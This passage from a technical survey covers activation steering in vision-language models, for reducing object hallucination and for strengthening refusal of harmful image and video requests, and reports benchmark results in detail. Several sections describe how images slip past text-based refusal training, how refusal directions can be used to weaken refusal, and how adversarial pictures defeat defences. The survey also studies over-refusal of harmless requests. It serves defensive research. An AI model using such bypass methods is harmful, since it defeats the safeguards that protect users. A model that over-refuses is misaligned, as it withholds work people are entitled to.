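*CASL* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to answering the objection, although its method is for interpreting features, not suppressing concepts. It edits attributes such as smiles only to check that a feature has the intended meaning. CASL trains an autoencoder on h-space activations, then uses a CLIP loss like the one in Asyrp to train a second matrix that turns features into a shift of the activation. The feature determines how strongly to edit each patch. The direction of the edit comes from the second matrix, which is trained to change the picture, rather than from the autoencoder's decoder, which is trained to reconstruct activations.

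He and colleagues measured precision by dividing the change in the target attribute by the average change in other attributes. CASL scored 4.5 for smiles, compared with 3.4 for the best competitor and 3.2 for Asyrp. Its lead was small for the other four attributes, and the test used only 32 images per attribute.

Their results also show that using more features can improve detection but make editing less precise. A classifier could tell smiling from unsmiling faces with 67% accuracy using the single best feature and 99% using the best 16. But smile edits became less precise when more than one feature was edited, especially at higher steering strengths. Features that together identify a smile evidently carry other information too, which a classifier can ignore but which affects the image when those features are edited.

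Lei and Yao's method subtracts the selected features' directions from the block outputs and caps the relative size of the change at each step at 0.2. On 142 I2P prompts, it reduced the number of images with exposed body parts from 59 to 1, while the best competing method left 16. The cap rules out the tenfold increases in length that Cassano and colleagues observed, and sharing one set of features across four blocks spreads the edit among them. But NudeNet, the detector used for these counts, would also pass a blank image, as would the UnlearnCanvas classifiers, so a count of artefacts is needed to tell whether the cap prevents them.

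## Can steering stop vision-language models from describing things that are not in the image?

Vision-language models sometimes describe objects that are not in the picture, such as a keyboard on an empty desk. Researchers call this object hallucination. One likely cause is the language prior, a model's tendency to write what usually follows in text, whatever the image shows. Descriptions of desks often mention keyboards, so the model may add one when the visual evidence is weak. (A question that the image can't answer is a different case, since the right response may be a refusal.)

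Most of this research relies on two tests, POPE and CHAIR. POPE asks yes-or-no questions of the form "Is there a [object] in the image?" The absent objects are chosen at random in the random setting, are common objects in the popular setting, and are objects that often appear alongside the ones in the picture in the adversarial setting. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models via Latent Space Steering*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024) reported that LLaVA-1.5, an older open model that most of these experiments use, answered 83.5% of the random questions correctly but only 76.0% of the adversarial ones. The gap fits the language-prior explanation, although a model could also learn from pictures that desks and keyboards go together.

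In the CHAIR test, the model describes a photograph in detail, and the objects it mentions are compared with a list of those present. CHAIR reports the share of descriptions that contain at least one invented object and the share of mentioned objects that are invented. If a photograph shows a desk, a laptop, a cup and a chair, and the model mentions all four plus a keyboard, the description counts as hallucinated and one in five of its objects is invented. A description that mentions only the desk and the laptop scores zero on both measures, the best possible result, although it leaves out half of the objects. CHAIR scores therefore mean little without recall, the share of real objects that the description mentions.

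### Steering the image encoder and the decoder

Liu and colleagues found that about 15% of an image encoder's features changed considerably when they added noise to a picture, even though its content remained recognisable. Averaging the features over many noisy copies reduced hallucinations, whereas noise alone increased them. But averaging requires running the encoder many times for every new picture, and it loses detail. Their method, Visual and Textual Intervention (VTI), therefore measures the effect of averaging in advance and adds it as a steering vector.

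To build the encoder's vector, the researchers took 50 pictures and made 50 copies of each with random patches hidden. For each picture, they averaged the copies' activations at every layer and token position, then subtracted the intact picture's activations. They used principal component analysis to find the main direction in the 50 differences, which leaves out most of what is specific to any one picture. The paper describes hiding a few patches but lists a mask ratio of 0.99, which normally means hiding almost the whole picture. The direction may therefore capture more than the effect of mild noise.

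The decoder's vector comes from pairs of captions for 50 pictures. One caption in each pair is accurate, and the other adds objects that often appear with the real ones but are not in the picture. The model processes the picture with each caption in turn. At each layer, VTI subtracts the last token's activation for the false caption from its activation for the accurate one. Principal component analysis again reduces the differences to one vector per layer.

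When the model runs, VTI adds the first vector, with strength α, at every layer and position of the encoder, and the second, with strength β, at every layer of the decoder. It uses the same two vectors for every image and question. On POPE, they raised average accuracy from 79.8% to 86.5% for LLaVA-1.5, from 76.3% to 81.8% for InstructBLIP and from 83.5% to 85.2% for Qwen-VL.

Without steering, 51.0% of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions on CHAIR contained an invented object. Steering the encoder alone reduced this to 43.2%, the decoder alone to 41.0%, and both to 35.8%. Recall rose from 75.2% to 76.8%, while the descriptions became about 8% shorter. Liu and colleagues used weaker steering for this test (α = 0.2 and β = 0.4, compared with 0.9 for both elsewhere) to keep the length similar.

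### The cost to other abilities

VTI did much worse in *REVIS* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which tested it on Qwen2.5-VL, a newer model. With descriptions of at most 64 tokens, VTI reduced the share with an invented object from 14% to 9%, but with descriptions of up to 512 tokens, it increased hallucination from 31% to 35%. It also lowered the model's score from 70.2 to 56.4 on MM-Vet, a test of open-ended questions that require skills such as reading text in images, general knowledge and arithmetic.

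They argue that such vectors mix information about the image with habits of language, and that adding the mixture at every layer disrupts the model's reasoning. To study this, they built a more direct vector for visual information. They ran the model on an accurate caption with and without the picture, then subtracted the average activation without the picture from the average with it. At low strengths this raw vector worked better than VTI's, but above about 0.5 it quickly got worse. At about 0.7 the model produced endless repetition or empty answers, and CHAIR fell to zero because the output named no objects, right or wrong.

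In the deep layers, the raw vector pointed partly in the same direction as the language prior. To measure the prior, Wu, Shi and colleagues removed the image and averaged the model's activations on captions with invented objects, then subtracted the average on replies such as "I don't see any image here." The resulting direction points from reporting that there is no image towards guessing what it shows.

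Their method, Revis, removes this direction from the raw vector by projection, much as Haas and colleagues removed age from their glasses vector, and steers with the remainder, v. Suppose the raw vector is (4, 3) and the language-prior vector, v_prior, is (2, 0). The part of the raw vector that points along v_prior is (4, 0), and removing it leaves v = (0, 3). Steering with the raw vector would have pushed the activation 4 units towards guessing and only 3 in the remaining direction. Steering with v doesn't push it towards guessing, so the model can tolerate a larger steering strength.

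The projection removes only the direction that v_prior captures, so other language habits may remain. That direction also includes any other difference between a detailed caption and a short apology, such as style. Very strong steering can still fail. At a strength of 1.5, LLaVA-1.5 answered a request to describe a tennis player with little more than "image.jpg".

Revis also steers much less often than VTI. It steers at a single layer, which it chooses with 100 calibration images. Starting from the last layer, it moves back until activations from correct answers align better with v, on average, than activations from wrong answers. A gate then starts steering only if a new activation's cosine similarity with v is unusually low. For Qwen2.5-VL, that means lower than for 80% of the activations from correct answers in the calibration set.

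The choice of layer has a large effect. On Qwen2.5-VL, steering layer 27 gave an MM-Vet score of 72.2, while steering layer 23 at the same strength gave 60.4 and increased hallucination. The gate made almost no difference on Qwen2.5-VL, but LLaVA-1.5 needed it. Without the gate, LLaVA-1.5 ended one description of a ribbon-cutting ceremony by repeating "until" hundreds of times.

The next table compares VTI and Revis in Wu, Shi and colleagues' tests, with descriptions of up to 512 tokens.

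| Model | Steering | Descriptions with an invented object | MM-Vet score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | None | 31% | 70.2 |
| | VTI | 35% | 56.4 |
| | Revis | 25% | 72.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | None | 30% | 47.0 |
| | VTI | 29% | 43.4 |
| | Revis | 26% | 47.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | None | 54% | 35.9 |
| | VTI | 35% | 32.9 |
| | Revis | 30% | 33.5 |

Revis preserved general ability on the two stronger models. On LLaVA-1.5, it lowered the MM-Vet score almost as much as VTI did, mainly because the recognition score fell from 41.9 to 36.1, although spatial awareness improved. Revis raised scores on MME, a broad set of yes-or-no questions, for all three models, while VTI lowered them.

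The hallucination figures are less certain because this CHAIR test used only 100 images, so each percentage point is a single description. With Revis, Qwen2.5-VL hallucinated in six fewer descriptions than it did unsteered. But Revis also reduced hallucination on Qwen3-VL, two InternVL models and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL.

### Choosing the vector by question

VTI uses the same vectors at the same strength for every question and every word. In *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the strength fixed but varied the vector. They sorted questions from two existing datasets into four groups by meaning and compared the model's activations on correct and incorrect answers within each group. The resulting directions differed clearly between groups.

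DMAS stores one truthfulness vector per group and uses the one whose group is closest in meaning to the user's question. It also uses a fixed vector for visual perception, computed by comparing clean images with noisy ones. It applies both vectors only to the attention heads (parallel units in a layer that move information between tokens) that showed the largest differences.

On LLaVA-1.5, DMAS reduced the share of CHAIR descriptions with an invented object from 51.0% to 30.8%. The choice of vector probably had nothing to do with this result, because DMAS chooses by the wording of the question and CHAIR makes the same request for every picture, so every description gets the same vector. MME gives better evidence because its questions vary. Choosing the vector for each question beat using a single combined vector on all four MME subtasks with both models. On Qwen-VL, the combined vector made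 answers about position worse than they were without steering.

DMAS also improved accuracy on ViQuAE, a set of questions that require outside knowledge, from 43.4% to 56.0%, while VTI reduced it slightly, to 42.3%. DMAS's gain is surprisingly large for a method meant to reduce hallucination, and it suggests that the truthfulness vectors affect more than how the model uses the image.

### Setting the strength token by token

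Many words in a description hardly depend on the image, such as "the" or the second half of a common phrase. *Steer Where It Matters* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this by comparing the probability of each token in a fixed answer with and without the image. Most probabilities barely changed, and a small fraction of tokens accounted for much of the total effect. If only 5% of tokens carry a consistent visual signal, averaging over all tokens shrinks that signal to a twentieth of its size, while the noise from the other tokens remains.

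Their method, TLVS, therefore computes a vector at each layer as the difference of means between the 5% of tokens that depend most on the image and the 5% that depend least. It then refines the vectors by further training on answers that people had corrected, while keeping the model's weights frozen.

To set the strength, TLVS predicts every new token twice, with and without the image. It measures how far the two predictions differ with the KL divergence, which is zero when they agree. The strength is

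λ = 1.5 × sigmoid((D − μ)/σ − 2.25)

where D is the divergence, μ = 0.091 and σ = 0.293 are its mean and standard deviation on calibration data, and the sigmoid is a smooth curve from 0 to 1. A token with average divergence gets a strength of only 0.14. At D = 0.75 the strength is 0.75, and at D = 1.5 it is 1.39. An optional cap lowers these values when the model is already confident.

An ablation on AMBER, another benchmark for image descriptions, shows the benefit of varying the strength. AMBER's coverage score measures how much of the picture's content a description includes. On LLaVA-1.5, the refined vectors at a fixed strength reduced the share of hallucinated descriptions from 36.4% to 28.1%, but coverage fell from 50.3% to 44.5%. With the adaptive strength, hallucination fell further, to 19.7%, and coverage rose to 51.8%. However, predicting each token twice doubles the running time.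 Revis uses only the activation already computed and adds almost no delay.

### Learning a vector from one example

Shi and colleagues use a fixed vector at a fixed strength, but they learn the vector by optimising it directly. They have the model describe each picture several times and look for a picture whose descriptions vary a lot in quality. They then train the vector on those descriptions to make the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely.

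A vector fitted to a single example could easily work only for that image. To limit this, a penalty keeps the vector close to a reference. A text-to-image model generates a new image from the vision-language model's description, and the reference is a weighted difference between the encodings of the original and generated images. Anything wrongly added in the description should appear in the generated image but not in the original.

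The resulting vector reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions with an invented object from 53.0% to 28.8%, while recall fell from 81.0% to 77.3%. In a separate comparison, vectors from ten random examples suppressed hallucination about as well as vectors from selected ones, but their average recall was 67.4%, against 77.6% for the selected ones, so optimising on a poorly chosen example evidently makes the model mention less.

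### Better use of the image or shorter answers?

A model can name fewer wrong objects simply by writing less. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction*, found that VTI shortens descriptions to some extent. They gave LLaVA-1.5 the same fixed text with and without steering and measured how close it was to ending its answer at each step. VTI brought the end-of-text token closer to being chosen throughout. When the model wrote freely, VTI made its descriptions 19% shorter, and stronger steering shortened them further.

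Their alternative, MESA, is meant to find a steering vector that doesn't change the rest of the model's behaviour. They train a small network to alter the image tokens so that the model's predictions resemble those it makes for blurred, masked or scrambled pictures. A second objective keeps the probabilities of less likely words close to their original values. They then derive the steering vector from how the activations change when the original image tokens replace the altered ones.

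The table shows CHAIR results for LLaVA-1.5, with the unsteered model's figure first in each cell. A dash means the figure is not in the main results.

| Method | Descriptions with an invented object | Invented share of mentioned objects | Recall | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VTI, original test | 51.0% → 35.8% | 15.2% → 11.1% | 75.2% → 76.8% | −8% |
| VTI, MESA paper's test | 48.8% → 40.7% | 13.4% → 12.0% | 77.7% → 75.1% | −19% |
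| MESA | 48.8% → 31.0% | 13.4% → 8.6% | 77.7% → 75.8% | −5% |
| Revis | 54.0% → 30.0% | 15.8% → 14.2% | – | – |
| DMAS | 51.0% → 30.8% | 15.2% → 11.4% | – | – |
| TLVS | 46.0% → 31.2% | 12.8% → 9.7% | 78.9% → 82.2% | – |
| One-example vector | 53.0% → 28.8% | 14.0% → 7.7% | 81.0% → 77.3% | – |

The table isn't enough to determine which method is best. Results for the same unsteered model range from 46.0% to 54.0%, a spread as large as many of the differences between methods. The papers used different samples of images, from 100 for Revis to 1,000 for MESA, and did not all generate text in the same way. Yin and colleagues' figures for VTI match those in the original VTI paper to the decimal, so they were probably taken from it rather than from a new run. The papers also don't share a common test of general ability. For example, only the Revis paper reports MM-Vet.

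Shorter descriptions can't explain most of the gains in the table. MESA cut the share of invented objects by about a third, while descriptions became only 5% shorter and recall fell by two points. On Qwen-VL, it reduced the share of descriptions with an invented object from 38.7% to 29.0%, with no loss of recall and slightly longer text. TLVS increased recall on LLaVA-1.5, but on Qwen2.5-VL recall fell from 86.7% to 83.9% as hallucination halved.

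The evidence for Revis is weaker. On LLaVA-1.5, it reduced the share of descriptions with an invented object by 44%, but the share of mentioned objects that were invented by only 10%. This could happen if the descriptions mentioned fewer objects, giving each fewer chances to contain an error, or if the same number of errors occurred in fewer descriptions. Knowing the descriptions' length, or their recall (the share of objects in the image that they mention), would help distinguish these explanations. On Qwen2.5-VL, the share of mentioned objects that were invented didn't improve (8.1% without steering and 8.2% with it).

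For comparison, Shi and colleagues tested RLAIF-V, which trains the model's weights on feedback from another AI system. It reduced the share of descriptions with an invented object to 18.1%, lower than any steering method in the table, but recall fell from 81.0% to 59.2%. Much of the reduction may come from the model saying less, so this problem is not specific to steering.

POPE avoids the issue of length because its answers are a single word. On its adversarial questions, Revis raised Qwen2.5-VL's recall, the share of present objects that the model recognised, from 79.9% to 86.4%. But the reported recall and F1 scores imply that precision, the share of "yes" answers that were right, fell from about 93% to 89%. The model said "yes" more often, including about objects that weren't there. DMAS had a similar effect on Qwen-VL, raising recall from 72.7% to 87.3% and lowering precision from 93.3%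 to 87.9%.

This is the opposite of excessive caution, and overall accuracy still improved. A POPE score can therefore rise because the model misses fewer objects, even if it invents more. VTI did better on LLaVA-1.5, where the model both missed and invented fewer objects on the adversarial questions. Precision rose from 76.1% to 84.3% and recall from 76.8% to 80.0%.

Liu and colleagues also found that VTI's decoder vector shifts attention from earlier text to the image tokens. This supports the idea that the model uses the image more, though attention weights are only indirect evidence of what determines an answer.

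### Vectors from a text-only model

Revis removes one language direction, but directions from language can also help a model with images. In *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) took vectors from text-only models and added them to vision-language models built on those models, such as PaliGemma 2, which combines an image encoder with the language model Gemma 2.

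They first tested whether such a vector affects the model's description of a picture. They gave PaliGemma 2 a plain yellow-orange image and steered its image tokens with a direction for "red" found in Gemma 2 with a sparse autoencoder. As the strength increased, the most likely answer changed from yellow-orange to orange and then to red. The direction therefore still worked after the training that added vision, although in this test it made the answer wrong.

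To improve answers, Gan and colleagues collected sentences containing a word for a spatial relation or a number. The steering vector was the average activation on those words minus the average on other words in the same sentences. They compared this difference of means with sparse-autoencoder features and directions from a linear classifier. They added each vector to the text tokens, the image tokens or both.

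The next table shows accuracy on questions from CV-Bench, a test of visual understanding, about spatial relations. For prompting, the researchers tried 30 instructions on training questions and kept the best one.

| Model | Unsteered | Best prompt | Difference of means, text tokens | Difference of means, image tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2, 3B | 76.0% | 74.0% | 83.3% | 78.7% |
| PaliGemma 2, 10B | 79.3% | 77.3% | 83.3% | 78.7% |
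| Idefics3, 8B | 73.3% | 75.3% | 80.0% | 76.7% |

Steering the text tokens worked better than steering the image tokens on all three models. The vector probably helps the decoder use spatial information it already has. The vector can't supply a detail that the encoder missed, because it contains no information about any particular picture. These questions have short answers, so the improvement can't come from shorter descriptions.

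The test was fairly small. All the scores are multiples of two thirds of a percentage point, which suggests 150 questions per task. The largest gain in the table would then be 11 questions. Counting improved less, by at most 3.3 points, and some combinations of vector and tokens made it slightly worse.

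## Does a refusal direction found with text work when the request includes an image?

A refusal direction is the difference between a model's average activations on requests it refuses and on requests it answers. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found such a direction in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Adding the direction to a model's activations makes the model refuse even harmless requests, and people can also use it to weaken refusal.

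In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) confirmed on two small text models that one direction is enough to control refusals that come from safety training. But even five directions were not enough to control refusals that came from an instruction to refuse everything. A direction found with harmful requests therefore doesn't control every kind of refusal.

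A refusal direction should remain in a language model after developers add an image encoder, as the direction for "red" did in PaliGemma 2. It is less clear whether the model's activations for requests with images fall at the right point along that direction.

### Why a picture can get past refusal training

Developers mostly use text to teach language models to refuse. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) points out that harmful image data is harder to collect, so vision-language models usually get little safety training of their own. A user can also put the harmful part of a request in the image. If the text asks only for the steps of "this activity", the text alone gives no reason to refuse.

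In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined different texts with different images to separate the effects of harmful text and harmful images in ten models. InternVL3.5-8B, for example, refused 92.3% of openly harmful requests without an image and 91.5% with a harmful image. When the text neutrally asked for the steps of the activity shown in the image, the model refused only 57.8% of requests. When the image spelled out the harmful request in words, refusal rose to 89.2%. Refusal therefore depended mainly on harmful words, whether they were in the text or the image.

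Most of the ten models followed this pattern, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate for openly harmful requests fell from 90.7% to 76.9% when a harmful image came with them. The researchers also selected requests that models nearly always refuse in text, so an image may matter more for less clear-cut requests.

### The shift towards "safe"

Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* that an image moves the model's activations towards those of safe requests. To test this, they paired each request with a version in which a caption replaced the image. The two versions have roughly the same meaning, so differences between their activations should come mainly from the format.

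They trained linear classifiers to tell safe from unsafe requests using the activation at the last token. In the middle layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, the classifiers were about 90% accurate on the caption versions. On the image versions, the same classifiers labeled about 95% of the safe requests and 70% of the unsafe ones as safe.

They also measured how closely the shift in activations from caption to image matched the direction from unsafe to safe. The cosine similarity was above 0.7 for harmful requests that the models answered and below 0.2 for those they refused. Even a blank image moved activations in the safe direction. This is a correlation, but the theory predicts it.

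A shift can't fully explain this, because the activations also carried less usable information about harm when it came from a picture. If images had moved every activation by the same amount, a classifier trained on the image versions would still have separated the two classes, but such classifiers reached only about 65%.

Zou and colleagues' correction, ShiftDC, gets the missing information from the caption. The model first captions the image and processes the caption version of the request. If x_image and x_caption are the two activations, m is their difference and s is the direction from unsafe to safe, ShiftDC computes

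x' = x_image − ((m · s) / (s · s)) s

Suppose s = (1, 0), the caption version gives the activation (−4, 1) and the image version gives (1, 3). The shift is m = (5, 2). ShiftDC subtracts the part of m along s, (5, 0), from the image activation, which gives (−4, 3). The activation now has the caption's safety score but keeps the rest of what the image contributed. The correction depends on the caption, so if the caption leaves out the harmful detail, the restored score will be wrong.

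On MM-SafetyBench, a set of harmful requests in several formats, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 69.3% of the requests written inside an image. Zou and colleagues reduced this to 39.7%, while the model's score on MM-Vet, a test of general ability, fell only from 30.5 to 30.4. They counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as an answer, so both percentages are approximate.

In the same test, not every image seemed to make a model less safe. When the images were generated pictures rather than written words, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 45.4% of the requests, slightly fewer than the 49.2% it answered when they were plain text. Two of the other four models also answered fewer, and one answered almost the same number. The large increases came from images that contained words.

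### Images can also make models refuse more

In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) repeated the blank-image test on newer models and often found the opposite effect. They attached the same white image to 100 harmless questions on sensitive subjects. Refusals rose from 12% to 63% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 12% to 46% for GPT-4o mini, but hardly changed for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Among models with public weights, Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate rose by about 30 percentage points, and three others showed no clear change.

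Pixtral-12B, by contrast, behaved as Zou and colleagues' theory predicts. A blank image raised its rate of harmful answers from 48% to 81%. Images therefore cause the shift towards safe only in some models. Zhang and colleagues measured only behaviour, so their results don't show what happened to the activations.

The color of the blank image also mattered. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the refusal rate was 22 points higher with a black square than with a white one of the same size. Measurements of how an image affects a model should therefore average over several images.

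### Using the text direction on images and video

MARS, a method from D'Incà and colleagues, takes a refusal direction from text alone and uses it to strengthen refusal of harmful images and videos. They ran each model on harmful and harmless text requests, kept the harmful ones it refused and the harmless ones it answered, and computed the difference between the two groups' mean activations at the last token of the prompt. They then scaled this difference to length 1 to get the direction d.

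Adding a fixed multiple of d would push every request towards refusal. They therefore began with a rule that lets the activation h determine the sign:

h' = h + α(h · d)d

The rule pushes h towards refusal if the score h · d is positive and towards answering if it is negative. This amplifies the model's existing tendency to refuse or answer the request, provided that a score of zero marks the boundary between the two.

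A refusal direction found with text did not work on requests with images in Gemma 3. Both harmful and harmless pictures had high positive scores, and steering at one layer made the model refuse 96.4% of the harmless ones. D'Incà and colleagues attribute this to a component that all images share and that happens to point towards refusal. Suppose this component adds 5 to every score, raising a harmful picture from 3 to 8 and a harmless one from −2 to 3. With α = 1, the steering rule then doubles both scores, which pushes both pictures towards refusal.

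To remove the shared component, they averaged the activations for randomly coloured images and subtracted this average from h. In the example, the coloured images score 5 on average, so the two pictures now score 3 and −2, and only the harmful one is on the refusal side. This correction doesn't require collecting harmful images.

This does not necessarily contradict Zou and colleagues' finding that images moved activations towards the safe side. Zou and colleagues compared each image with its caption, whereas D'Incà and colleagues measured scores from zero. Gemma 3 refused only 0.1% of the harmless images before steering, so a high raw score evidently did not mean the model would refuse.

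MARS also adds a gate, which leaves activations with a negative score alone, and sets the strength automatically. It measures the distance r from the re-centred activation to the nearer of two points, the average refused text request and the average answered one. For any positive score, the formulas then reduce to

h' = h + r d

The size of the score does not affect the strength of the steering, so a harmless picture that scores barely above zero is steered as strongly as a clearly harmful one at the same distance. This may be one reason some over-refusal remains.

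D'Incà and colleagues tested five models with between 4 and 9 billion parameters. In the image test, they asked the models to caption 5,000 pairs of harmful and harmless pictures. In the video test, they combined harmful videos with harmless-looking text. Each cell gives the refusal rate before and after steering.

| Model | Harmful images | Harmless images | Harmful videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 18.2% → 43.3% | 0.1% → 1.3% | not tested |
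| Molmo2 | 0.2% → 68.1% | 0.1% → 7.3% | 28.8% → 69.2% |
| InternVL 3.5 | 11.2% → 70.4% | 0.5% → 10.3% | 4.7% → 11.9% |
| Qwen3-VL | 14.2% → 78.5% | 0.1% → 2.2% | 28.8% → 88.2% |
| Qwen3.5 | 22.9% → 51.1% | 0.1% → 0.6% | 26.2% → 78.2% |

A refusal direction found with text also works on images, and in three of the four models tested it works on video too. The exception, InternVL 3.5, still refused only 11.9% of the harmful videos with the direction applied. With SASA, which trains a classifier on harmful images, it refused 76.9%, so the model is capable of refusing many more.

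Re-centring was essential for some models. Without it, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of the harmless images and InternVL 3.5 refused 63.9%. Steering every layer instead of one chosen layer also failed. Molmo2 and Gemma 3 then refused almost no harmful images.

The refusal rates count replies that contain standard refusal phrases, so they don't measure whether the other replies were harmful. On a second benchmark, which combines harmful images with harmful instructions, a safety classifier also judged the replies. The share it rated safe rose from 37.4% to 82.1% for Gemma 3 and from 62.6% to 79.8% for InternVL 3.5.

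Four of the five models kept their scores on MMMU, a set of university-level questions about images. Qwen3.5 fell from 50.8% to 38.2%. D'Incà and colleagues describe this as modest over-refusal, but it is a loss of about a quarter of the score. Qwen3.5 had refused very few harmless pictures in the captioning test, so captioning alone is a poor test of side effects.

In Li and colleagues' analysis, about five directions captured most of the measurable text signal for refusal, while the visual signal was spread over at least 50. This is a reason to expect a single text direction to have limited effect on requests with images. It can still help, because it only needs to give harmful images higher scores than harmless ones, but it will miss some harmful images. After steering with MARS, the five models still captioned between 22% and 57% of the harmful pictures.

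### A defence built from images

*Steering Away from Harm* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2024) builds its steering vectors from images instead of text. Its method, ASTRA, mainly defends against images whose pixels an attacker has altered to make the model comply with harmful requests.

For each of 16 such pictures, they hid random sets of image tokens 96 times and recorded how likely the model was to begin a compliant answer. A linear model fitted to these results identified the 15 tokens that contributed most to the attack. The steering vector v is the average activation with the whole altered picture minus the average with those tokens hidden. They left the user's question empty so that v would not depend on a particular request.

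While the model generates its answer, ASTRA subtracts v in proportion to how far the activation already points that way:

h' = h − α max(‖h‖ cos(h − h₀, v), 0) v/‖v‖

Here h₀ is the average activation over many image-and-text queries. It has the same purpose as the coloured images in MARS. Both are used because activations tend to cluster far from zero and their raw angles carry little information about harm.

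The table shows how much this correction and the selection of tokens contributed on Qwen2-VL, for the smallest pixel changes tested.

| Defence | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| None | 67.3% |
| Vector from selected tokens, no re-centring | 50.0% |
| Vector from the entire image, re-centred | 46.8% |
| Vector from selected tokens, re-centred (ASTRA) | 6.1% |

ASTRA reduced the rate on MiniGPT-4 from 44.6% to 9.1%. The method had little effect on ordinary use. MM-Vet scores changed by at most about two points, the models answered as many safe questions as before, and the time per token hardly increased.

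The defence was weaker when attackers knew the steering vector and the other settings and designed new images to defeat them. MiniGPT-4 answered only 13.6% of the harmful requests, but Qwen2-VL answered 58.2%, not far below its rate without any defence. Wang and colleagues describe the protection as robust in most cases, which overstates the result for Qwen2-VL.

They also tried vectors built from text. With a refusal vector, Qwen2-VL still answered 29.1% of the requests, and it refused more harmless inputs too. A vector built from text prompts that get past refusal had no effect on that model. They concluded that textual and visual attacks work differently, so a defence should use visual examples.

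MARS suggests that the refusal vector, a text direction, may also have performed poorly because nobody had corrected for the component that images share. ASTRA's vectors, which were built from images, reduced the success of a text-only attack on Qwen2-VL from 81.8% to 30.9%, so text and image attacks must have something in common. Neither paper compares ASTRA with MARS, and their tests used different models and attacks.

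The three methods differ in what a developer has to supply:

| | ShiftDC | MARS | ASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples for the direction | Safe and unsafe requests with captions | Harmful and harmless text requests | 16 altered pictures |
| Correction for the image | A caption of each new image | Average over coloured images | Average over image-and-text queries |
| Extra work for each request | Writing and processing a caption | Almost none | Almost none |

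MARS is the easiest to prepare because text examples are plentiful and coloured squares are easy to make. ASTRA needs examples of the attack and a steering strength tuned on similar examples, and this extra preparation is worthwhile if altered pictures are the main threat.

### Refusal in the vision layers

The methods described so far steer the language model. Karamat, Hassan and Chamon (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Safety Geometry in Vision-Language Models*, instead steered the image encoder of Qwen3-VL-4B. At each layer, they computed the difference between the mean activations for unsafe and safe images, then amplified or reversed each token's component along that direction, using the same formula as D'Incà and colleagues' first rule.

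The experiment used two groups of layers where the geometry suggested a difference between safe and unsafe images. At layer 20, the two classes' scores along the direction overlapped only a little. The next table shows how steering all the image tokens affected refusal.

| Layers steered | α | Unsafe images refused | Safe images refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 84% | 32% |
| 7–10 | 1 | 94% | 60% |
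| 7–10 | −4 | 96% | 88% |
| 18–20 | 1 | 82% | 32% |
| 18–20 | −4 | 84% | 20% |

Steering the early layers had a strong effect, but most of the extra refusals were mistakes. At α = 1, the refusal rate rose by 10 percentage points on unsafe images and 28 points on safe ones. Steering only the first 11 tokens changed almost nothing, so the effect depends on tokens across the image.

When the later layers were steered, the model refused between 80% and 84% of unsafe images at every strength. Refusal of safe images varied more and reached 66% at the strongest positive setting, so steering these layers had some effect. All the percentages are even numbers, which suggests that each was measured on 50 images and that a difference of a few points means little.

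When Karamat and colleagues multiplied all the activations in the later layers (18–22) by 1.15 in a separate test, refusal of unsafe images rose from 72% to 96%, and refusal of safe ones rose from 26% to 91%. These layers therefore did affect the decision, but not through the direction that separated the classes so well. The steering experiments used a single model, although the researchers found broadly similar geometry in InternVL2.5-4B.

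A direction that indicates whether an image is unsafe does not necessarily control whether the model refuses it, because steering works only if later layers respond to the direction. Similarly, *Minionese* (2026) reports that Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in language models in 2025. A language model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

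A model can also argue for refusal in its written reasoning and still comply. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports tests in which models had to mark a person or object in an image in response to harmful requests. On one benchmark, VisionReasoner-7B argued for refusal in its written reasoning on 64.5% of requests, yet it marked a target more than 99% of the time.

Different refusal directions can also have much the same effect. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals and found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, but steering with them led to the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

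MARS chooses which layer to steer by how well text activations separate there and how consistent the direction is across datasets. Both criteria measure what can be read from a layer, not how much steering there changes the model's behavior. The choice worked reasonably well in the language part of five models. But in the image encoder of Qwen3-VL-4B, clear separation would have suggested steering at layer 20, which hardly changed the refusal of unsafe images.

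## Can steering make a vision-language model refuse only what it should?

A fixed refusal vector pushes the model towards refusing every request, including harmless ones. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that amplifying one feature in Phi-3 Mini, a text-only model, made it refuse more harmful prompts, including adversarial ones, but also made it refuse more safe prompts and do worse on tests of unrelated abilities. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering to Say No*, steered LLaVA-1.5-7B to refuse some subjects and answer others. Without special protection for the allowed questions, the model refused 97% of them, along with 95% of the forbidden ones.

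### Measuring over-refusal on images

*MOSSBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) contains 300 harmless requests with images that tend to trigger refusals. A third of the images contain something that only looks dangerous, such as a dinosaur sculpture. Another third show harm as part of a message against it, such as a prohibition sign over a scene of domestic violence. The rest can be misread in an absurd way. In one, a girl holds a parrot and the user asks whether it is safe to "put it in a cage", and some models take "it" to mean the girl.

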